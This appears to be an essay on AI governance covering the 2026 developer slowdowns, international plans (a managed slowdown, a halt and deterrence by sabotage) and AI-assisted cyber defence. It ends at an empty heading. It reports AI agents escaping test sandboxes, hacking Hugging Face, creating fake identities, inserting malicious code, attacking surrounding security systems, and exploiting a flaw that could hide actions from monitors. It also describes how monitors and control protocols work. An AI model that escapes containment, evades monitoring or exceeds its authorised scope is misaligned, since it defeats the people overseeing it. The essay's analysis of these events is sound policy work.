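Bostrom's plan treats deployment as the main danger, and depends on developers being able to hold a finished system safely while they study it at leisure. In 2026, several AI systems broke out of their test environments before any public release. Developers therefore have to secure their laboratories first, and stop earlier if they cannot contain the systems they already have. The escapes do not refute the argument for saving most of the delay for later.

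### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers later found that the agents had built their own message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta separately reported similar escapes during internal testing. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions in its own cyber tests, most of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

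These incidents, and the growing hacking ability of the newest models, led to a series of slowdowns:

| Announced or reported | Developer | What stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face attack and the hacking ability of a new model, Astra |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests, and some higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Security and alignment work after breaches in its own tests |
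| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, until 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next flagship model, for at least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it |

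Many current models learn to act as agents during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which they attempt tasks and are rewarded for good results. OpenAI used the August pause to isolate its training systems better and extend its monitoring, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The new monitors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators. If they detect a likely breach of a critical boundary, OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, so the slowdown also made later work more expensive.

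OpenAI had committed in advance to pausing at this point. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to halt model development when a model reached its "Critical" level of risk, and that this was the first time it had paused parts of its development over safety. Some Astra training and testing continued during the pause where it met the new security requirements.

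OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the large training run restarted on 28 August, and the company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI had also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when a task was very hard. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already knew about.

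The next failure came within weeks, in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. This is a small example of the AI safety feedback loop, in which AI labour strengthens defences against AI. But three weeks later the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had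 not verified the fixes.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported citing the Wall Street Journal, delayed the model's release, not its training. The delay protects users and the wider world from the model but lets the company keep using it internally, including for research on its successor.

Anthropic went furthest by delaying pre-training, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pre-training from November to January and may delay it further if security has not improved enough by then. Dozens of engineers had left capabilities work for safety, security and monitoring teams, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that they would recover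 some of the lost time.

All these slowdowns were short compared with what other protections require. OpenAI's two general training pauses totalled less than four weeks, while some of the monitoring hardware for a treaty would take years. On Greenblatt's scale, the slowdowns are far closer to Plan C than to Plan A. But they show that companies can stop valuable work, move staff to safety and start again under stricter rules, which sceptics could reasonably have doubted a year earlier.

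### From pledges to common rules

A company's promise to stop is weaker if it depends on what rivals do. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The condition makes sense in the race example, where holding back alone is the worst outcome. But if two evenly matched companies both adopt it, neither will pause first.

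On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it would not need one for its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this difference might put the two companies on separate release schedules just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a caution flag in a motor race, when drivers slow down and officials punish anyone who overtakes. The comparison fails, as Siegler acknowledged, because AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

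After the Hugging Face attack, prominent safety experts signed a public letter on "pacing" the frontier that called for coordination between countries. On 12 September Amodei took up the phrase in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This is roughly how players in a stag hunt should behave, with each signalling that it will hold back if the others do. However, such signals are easy to send, and *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) noted that there was still pressure to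 accelerate from elsewhere.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to make restraint compulsory. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios report, lists his proposals, including risk assessments, independent audits, government authority to block training or release, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one.

The waiting period directly slows the feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps build the next. Suppose a new generation takes 180 days to build and developers need the previous one to build it. A 60-day wait lengthens the cycle by a third. If AI help had cut the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would triple it, so the rule slows development most when development is fastest. The real effect would be smaller, since a company could keep working with its older models during the wait. Amodei would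 allow limited exceptions for safety work, and regulators could extend the period considerably.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to demonstrate safeguards at one level before moving to the next, starting with people's ability to see and understand what the model is doing. They suggested "perplexity", which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as a rough measure of intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare. According to UA.News, OpenAI did not specify what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

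David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies already in the lead. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits, while small companies with many specialised models cannot. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves the threshold to regulators, so it is unclear how far Sacks's objection applies. In response to the general charge of regulatory capture, the economist Alex Tabarrok said that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public.

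The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a different criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out very well if everyone does their job. Whether this is right matters for the length of any delay. Six weeks spent fixing security holes and moving staff could help a lot if safety is mainly a matter of careful engineering, but six weeks is very little time if safety depends on unsolved scientific problems.

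AI companies and their suppliers have commercial reasons both for and against slowing down. The Semafor editor Reed Albergotti thinks slower development would benefit the laboratories, because each new model costs so much more than the last. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, rejects the call for a slowdown. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 16% on the day it announced its delay. The delay evidently didn't drive investors away, but it may have had nothing to do with the rise, since a broker recommended the shares and the company joined a share index on the same day.

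Competition law is a further obstacle, since rivals that agree to slow down may look like a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law requiring a slowdown would settle the question, but Congress had not passed one eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

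## Proposed international arrangements: managed slowdown, halt and deterrence

An American law would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without restricting anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A longer delay needs an arrangement covering every country able to build dangerous AI.

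Scher's group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a halt. *AI 2040* (July 2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposes a managed slowdown called "Plan A". The United States and China would keep developing AI under common rules and delay superintelligence until 2040. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence, with each state threatening to sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence for itself.

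| | Plan A | Halt | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The capability of new models, under a ceiling that rises over time | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | One state's attempt to dominate the others through AI |
| Who enforces it | The US and Chinese governments, with auditors in each other's data centres | A coalition led by the US and China | Each state, against its rivals |
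| How people use AI meanwhile | New models up to the level of the best human experts | Existing models and small new ones | Anything that does not provoke an attack |
| How it ends | Governments hand some powers to aligned AI, and superintelligence follows | Developers learn to build superintelligence safely, perhaps after decades | No fixed end |

### Plan A, step by step

According to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the scenario's six named authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt. The 7% estimate of takeover risk belongs to a different document, Greenblatt's own "Plan A" of 2025.

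*AI 2040* presents its recommendation as a story that begins in a world on course for superintelligence in 2030. The story assumes that the American government then makes only good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a named author, explains these assumptions in *Introducing Plan A*.

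The two governments first declare their compute and take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of these chips. On Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. The project's estimate looks optimistic compared with Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that around a million chips would stay unaccounted for even after more investigation.

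The chips then go to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, so the first deal has to be cruder. For about six months in 2029, nobody does any large-scale AI research, and companies only run the models they already have. States could check such a ban with declarations and physical inspections, without seeing each other's algorithms. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the sequence as a rushed stopgap that develops into a mature regime. The order makes sense because frightened governments can probably agree to halt research sooner than they can agree on detailed rules for conducting it.

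In the early 2030s, development speeds up again. The same companies train the models, but in monitored data centres and below a ceiling on capability that both governments raise at the same time. Regulators try to get most of the improvement from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because algorithms are harder to contain. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for a share of the wealth, data centres on their territory and access to the models.

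The ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, when AIs reach roughly the level of the best human experts. Plan A's safety case rests on controlling these AIs rather than assuming they are aligned. They run in guarded data centres, AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do, and people investigate anything suspicious. The AIs cure diseases, produce enormous economic growth and do most of the world's alignment research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work if growth were much slower.

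Around 2040, once everyone is confident that the AIs are aligned, governments hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". This includes control of nuclear weapons, so that no leader can use these weapons to start a war or stage a coup. Elected and party leaders keep control of ordinary policy. In the story, superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander thinks people should wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs say they need that long to be sure.

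### Publishing the research

Each government needs to see what happens in the other's data centres. Plan A also opens the research to the public, which the *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls Total Research Transparency. Developers publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments. They withhold some training data and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), because anyone with the weights could run a copy.

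The plan separates inference data centres, which run approved models for customers, from research data centres, where companies train new models. Research data centres are much more dangerous because an intelligence explosion could start there. Each one keeps model weights in a sealed database that nobody may look at directly. A second database holds nearly everything else, including the AIs' written reasoning. The public can request material from it, or buy computing time to run their own experiments on half-trained models. Everything that leaves the building goes into a public record.

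To stop anyone smuggling out the weights, the plan limits all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and auctions that capacity. At that rate, a thief who used the whole channel could still take a one-terabyte model in under twelve days. Alexander says stealing the expert-level AIs over a network would take decades, which at this speed implies models of several hundred terabytes. Protecting smaller models depends on someone noticing the theft in the public record, and a competent thief would disguise the weights as ordinary data.

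The authors recommend openness mainly because they expect governments to regulate badly. Officials would have to decide how high to set the ceiling, which algorithms to ban and whether a safety case is good enough. If they alone could see the evidence, they would depend on advice from employees of the companies they regulate. If the evidence were public, outside researchers could find the errors, and courts could tell a fair regulator from a corrupt one. Openness would also make it much harder for a company or government to train a hidden loyalty into a model.

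Openness also reduces the reward for racing. Developers can currently read much of their models' reasoning, and many researchers would like to keep it that way. A company might still work on models that reason in an unreadable form because it fears a rival will do so first. If companies could see all of each other's research, they would know whether a rival had started, and they could expect any advantage they gained to spread immediately.

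The price is that covert projects can read the research too. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* makes very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under different rules:

| Rule | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Developers publish nearly everything | 67% |
| Researchers work inside a secure area and only redacted reports come out | 47% |
| Researchers also cannot leave or communicate with the outside | 14% |

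The authors say they are not security experts and would welcome better estimates. They accept the extra leakage because they fear poor regulation more than covert projects. They admit that companies might avoid safety tests that could produce embarrassing results if everyone could see those results, and that the leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the idea. Kokotajlo nevertheless listed the idea second among the plan's principles, after buying time, in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox.

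In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic instead wanted security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading their discoveries. The critic feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials shared such a secret, since either government could then secretly run the algorithm. The critic conceded that this would still very probably end in extinction, and valued secrecy only for the delay. Secrecy therefore helps most when combined with other measures that make good use of the extra time.

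### The halt

Scher and colleagues propose stopping AI development before it produces systems that can automate AI research. Their draft agreement bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover models of a size that developers have already built. A hundred H100 chips would reach the lower threshold in about three days at the rough speed assumed earlier, so a well-equipped university laboratory would need approval for some of its work.

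Under a halt, society would give up the benefits of better models, but people could keep using existing AI, so a halt should win support more easily than a ban on AI.

Carlsmith cites a rate of algorithmic progress that halves the compute needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit could after five years achieve what would take about 180 times as much compute today. If algorithms improved at a quarter of that speed, the factor would be less than four. The agreement therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would enforce this ban through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. It is the hardest part of the halt to check, because a few people can work on an algorithm without many chips.

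An executive council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and other states with significant power over AI could be added. Countries that join the agreement would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refuse would face restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment, economic sanctions and visa bans. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the project.

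The halt would last until researchers can build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that no regulator or standards body can approve a safe design when nobody knows how to align such a system. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, industry would lose money, and the enforcement powers would create some risk of authoritarian rule. In 2025 they believed that the agreement would work technically if states implemented it then, but that further progress in AI could weaken it. They saw no political will for it, so they describe a series of smaller steps that lead up to it.

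### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to do anyway, which is to sabotage any rival's attempt to build an AI system that could dominate them. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A threatened state could start with spying, then secretly damage a training run through hackers or insiders. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre itself. If every state expects such a response, none has much to gain from trying to build a dominant system.

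The analogy with nuclear weapons is loose. A nuclear power can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, but sabotage works only if it comes before the rival finishes, so a state that notices too late may have lost for good. The authors suggest making the standoff safer by stating in advance what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities, and letting inspectors show that ordinary commercial projects are harmless.

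The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals may not be able to tell when a project is close enough to superintelligence to trigger a response. Chips and spending are poor measures of a project's progress, and a breakthrough in algorithms can come quickly and with little outward sign. A state could miss a real attempt at superintelligence or attack a harmless project by mistake.

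Suppose that 5% of large AI projects are real attempts, and that a certain warning sign appears in 80% of those and in 10% of ordinary projects. When a government sees the sign, the chance that it is looking at a real attempt is only about 30%. If it strikes whenever the sign appears, seven attacks in ten will hit the wrong target, and one real attempt in five will still escape. (The numbers are invented, but any warning sign for a rare event has this problem.)

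Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need perfect knowledge. In their view, a government only has to believe that its rival would probably find out about an attempt to automate AI research at full scale. Such an attempt would involve large data centres and many employees, and intelligence agencies have ways to watch both.

This addresses the worry about missed attempts better than the worry about false alarms. Uncertainty may make a developer more careful, but it may also lead a frightened rival to strike early. The trigger is also likely to come gradually, as companies let AI do a growing share of their research, so there may be no obvious moment to act. And if AI makes hacking harder, as Carlsmith warns, states will have to choose between bombing and doing nothing.

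Deterrence also does little about misalignment in the projects it permits. A state could lose control of a commercial model that no rival had thought worth attacking. But deterrence needs no treaty, so it may be the option left if negotiations fail. The other two designs include some deterrence as a backup. The halt allows the coalition to disrupt a dangerous project, and Plan A puts data centres where a rival can seize them.

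### The dispute over Plan A's data centres

Plan A builds a huge stock of chips while holding back progress in algorithms, which creates an unusually large compute overhang. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls this "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, governments could use the chips for a faster intelligence explosion than the one they had postponed.

Under the plan, the data centres holding each side's newest computers would be on territory the other side can reach. The two governments would promise to destroy these computers if the deal failed, so a government that broke the agreement would lose the machines that made breaking it attractive.

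On invented numbers, if Plan A collapsed after eight years, the two governments would have to destroy about 94% of its chips to make the collapse no more dangerous than that of an agreement that fixed the number of chips but let algorithms improve. Under Plan A, the number of chips doubles every year and algorithms do not improve, so after eight years developers have 256 times the effective compute they started with. Under the other agreement, the compute needed for a given capability halves every two years, so they have 16 times. The governments could probably destroy 94% of the chips at a few enormous sites, provided both act.

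The two governments might not act as agreed. In a crisis, a general may prefer to capture the rival's data centres and keep them, which would leave one side in control of them all. Each side would also want to move first, and an attack on a guarded site could start a war. The location of the data centres helps because neither government has to trust the other to destroy its own machines, but leaders would still have to keep a promise made in 2030 while under great pressure to break it.

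Plan A's choice has one advantage over letting algorithms improve: military force can destroy data centres but not knowledge of a method. A commenter who had worked on the scenario proposed the opposite approach, called "Plan A*", which would let algorithmic research continue and restrict the supply of chips. The commenter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would leave less hardware available to fuel rapid AI progress, but better algorithms would make each hidden chip more useful every year, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites.

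A halt would also leave an overhang. If it collapsed, the chips that serve existing models could go back to training within days, and the draft agreement tracks new chips but allows their production to continue. The overhang would be smaller than under Plan A only if people bought fewer chips because they had no better models to run on them.

### Would a halt last?

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, holds that only a halt would work. Supporters of a halt object to Plan A on the grounds that even expert-level AIs are too dangerous to build when nobody can check their aims. The AIs might also produce alignment research with flaws that no human notices, and governments would then give real power to AIs that had, in effect, certified themselves.

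The AI Futures Project argues that a long halt would collapse. Alexander cites arms control agreements, noting that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years and the START treaties held for a few decades before they lapsed. *Executive summary*, a reader's account of the plan, adds that the race would then resume, perhaps in worse political conditions. A longer halt also gives covert projects more time and reduces the hardware they need.

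These are good arguments against a permanent halt, but they also apply to Plan A, which has to hold from about 2029 to 2040. Its AIs would be far more valuable by the end than today's, so the temptation to break away would be greater. Plan A is better than a halt only if its years are much more productive, which depends on whether people can get honest alignment research from expert-level AIs they do not trust. If they can, ten years with those AIs may be more useful than thirty without them, but otherwise Plan A would bring the world closer to the danger over those ten years.

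People disagree about how to use the extra decades a halt would provide. One participant in the online discussion suggested making humans more intelligent, by genetic or other means, and leaving decisions about superintelligence to wiser descendants. A scenario co-author replied that raising the whole population's intelligence was very unlikely even within 60 years, and that a small enhanced group might build superintelligence faster. The co-author thought better public debate or reliable lie detectors could also make the world better prepared for superintelligence.

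The two camps are closer than this suggests. *AI 2040* includes a long halt, "Plan S", as an alternative, and in the same discussion its authors' side called Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. The six-month stop in 2029 is a short version of Plan S, so governments could begin the same way under either plan and postpone the argument about whether to restart.

### Would China cheat?

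Critics of any agreement with China often say that China would sign and then build superintelligence in secret. Plan A assumes that both governments will try. A reply on behalf of the Plan A project, under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says that a covert effort would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, even if its government prepared well. The effort would be hard to hide, and it could not easily use the expert-level AIs permitted under the deal for its research, because inspectors would monitor their use. Alexander reports the project's estimate that a covert effort would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason Plan A has a deadline.

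The 30-fold gap can shrink if algorithmic progress leaks. Suppose licensed developers improve their algorithms enough during the deal to cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 64, or six halvings. If 67% of that progress leaks, a covert project gains about four halvings and needs one-sixteenth as much compute. It would then be in the position of a laboratory with about half the compute that the leaders had before the deal. With the strictest secrecy, and 14% leakage, it would be in the position of a laboratory with about 6% of that compute. Plan A's openness is therefore much safer if regulators hold algorithmic progress down, so its two main policies depend on each other more than they first appear to.

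The United States might also be tempted to cheat. If it started with more chips than China, hiding the same 1.5% would give it a larger secret stock. Alexander argues that China has a good reason to accept a deal because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing. For the same reason, the United States may refuse, since a tie would end its lead. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

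### Where diplomacy stands

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The two presidents also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

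VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes specialists on what such a channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and then the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to use the channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might be close to the most the relationship allows.

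An incident channel does not limit training or count chips, so it does far less than Plan A or a halt would, but it could make deterrence less dangerous. If an accident like the Hugging Face break-in happened on a Chinese network, it could look like an American attack, and a quick, believable explanation might prevent retaliation.

On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' next meeting would advance the Dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese organisations rent abroad.

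Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that China's state news agency quoted Xi as wanting AI to "remain under human control".

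So the leaders had their exchange by November, but press reports of the summit describe no separate session of the Dialogue, and it is unclear whether officials met to compare testing methods. The military pledge covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit what developers may build. Bessent did not say how either side would check compliance, and said the pledge would not affect the competition between them. The two presidents were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

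## Defensive technology against cyber, biological and persuasion attacks

Defences such as patched software and stockpiles of good masks protect people whether or not the United States and China agree to limit AI. Much of the work looks worthwhile even to people who expect little trouble from AI. But attackers can use the same AI as defenders, often for the same task.

### Defence before attack

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) sets out the basic strategy of "differential technological development", which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. Even if people will eventually invent everything possible, the order matters, because a fast vaccine method is worth much more before an easy way of making pathogens appears than after it. If the protection can't come first, a shorter gap still helps, since other measures or luck may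 prevent a disaster in the meantime. Bostrom advises against work on laser enrichment of uranium, which would make bomb material easier to produce, but supports work on monitoring disease outbreaks. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, point to low-emission energy as a case where people already use timing in this way.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, adds the condition that defensive technology should not give more power to a central authority, because the authority may itself be a source of danger (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*). He calls this approach "d/acc", which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He also thinks that accelerating everything equally would lead to a world where attack is easy and someone could offer protection in return for permanent rule.

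Buterin found the objection about time most compelling. If AI matches humans in three years and far exceeds them three years later, there is no time to build all the defences, so people must also slow the dangerous work. To slow it, he would start with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. If that were too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. His version of d/acc therefore now includes slowing down, though people sometimes present d/acc as an alternative to it.

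*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technologies are not inherently defensive. Missile defence, for example, can be very destabilising, because a state that feels protected by it may be more willing to strike first. The essay concludes that peace comes more from statecraft than from inventions. The argument is good when applied to rival armies, but it is weak for air filters, since nobody can use them to attack. The essay itself accepts that some defensive work is very promising, especially in biology.

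Bostrom describes a more basic limit on developing protections before the weapons they counter. Doing so gains time, but it is not a lasting solution if the protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attack keeps the advantage however far technology advances.

### What shifts the balance

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) expresses it as the ratio of what the defender spends to the least an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success. A higher ratio means an easier attack. If a company spends $3 million on security and an attacker needs at least $1 million to get in, the ratio is 3.

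The ratio can change when both sides put in more effort, even if they do so equally. AI is likely to have this effect, because it lets both sides search for many more software flaws. Suppose a program contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number is

A × (N − D) / N

Suppose an attacker and a defender search equally hard for the same ten flaws, and the attacker can use only those the defender misses. On average, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 when each finds nine, and none when both find all ten. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because they mostly find different flaws, but later helps the defender, who misses fewer and fewer.

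The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. But programmers keep writing new code, and the good outcome happens only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers create them.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages on both sides. Attackers need only one success and choose when and whom to strike, while defenders are more numerous but have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems running. Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) stresses that managing complicated technology well helps an organisation with both attack and defence. Her work for Harvard's Belfer Center concludes that it makes sense to speak of a balance only for a particular operation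 between particular adversaries. For example, a bank and a rural hospital running the same software can be in very different positions.

Adding layers of security can offset a large increase in the number of attacks. If each layer independently stops 90% of the attacks that reach it, three extra layers cancel out a thousandfold increase. But layers are seldom independent, and one stolen administrator's password may let an attacker through all of them.

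### Finding, fixing and installing

Repairing a software flaw takes three stages. First, someone finds the flaw, often by "fuzzing", which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. Second, someone changes the code to remove the flaw without breaking anything else, and the maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to review the change. Third, everyone who runs the program has to install the new version.

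AI speeds up the first two stages much more than the third. A phone can install an update overnight, but a hospital may have to take a scanner out of use and test it again, and some old industrial controllers no longer have a supplier to write updates. Once a repair is published, attackers can also find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Microsoft released a repair for a Windows flaw in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to hit more than 200,000 computers.

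Adding the installation of repairs to Garfinkel and Dafoe's example shows that better searching makes the world safer only if installation keeps up. When each side has found nine of the ten flaws, the defender has, on average, repaired 8.1 of the attacker's nine and missed 0.9. If only half of all machines have installed the repairs, the average machine is open to about five flaws (half of the 8.1, plus the 0.9), twice as many as at the worst point in the original model.

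The organisations likely to suffer are those that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls "trailing-edge", where attackers have help from AI but defence still depends on human staff with a long list of updates to install.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best public test of automatically finding and fixing software vulnerabilities is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. Each finalist's system worked for about 143 hours without human help, with a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026).

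The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that the language models could not rely on memorised answers. A repair earned more points than a proof that a flaw existed, because it saves developers more work. Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score. Most systems combined fuzzing with language models, which wrote inputs for the fuzzer or pointed it at suspicious code.

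According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and a successful task cost about $152. The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

These results are very good, but the totals combine seven systems, so anyone using just one should expect to find fewer flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* also shows that all 11 repairs for unplanted flaws were in Java programs. The teams repaired no unplanted flaws in C, the language in which a great deal of critical software is written.

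The competition's aftermath is a better guide to the future than its scores. All seven teams released their systems publicly, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that every one remained largely unusable outside the team that built it, because each depended on competition infrastructure that no longer existed. After they moved the winning system to an ordinary setting, it found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them severe, in eight projects. The technology therefore worked outside the competition, but someone had to adapt it first, and the defenders who most needed the tools were poorly placed to do that.

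### Early access for defenders in 2026

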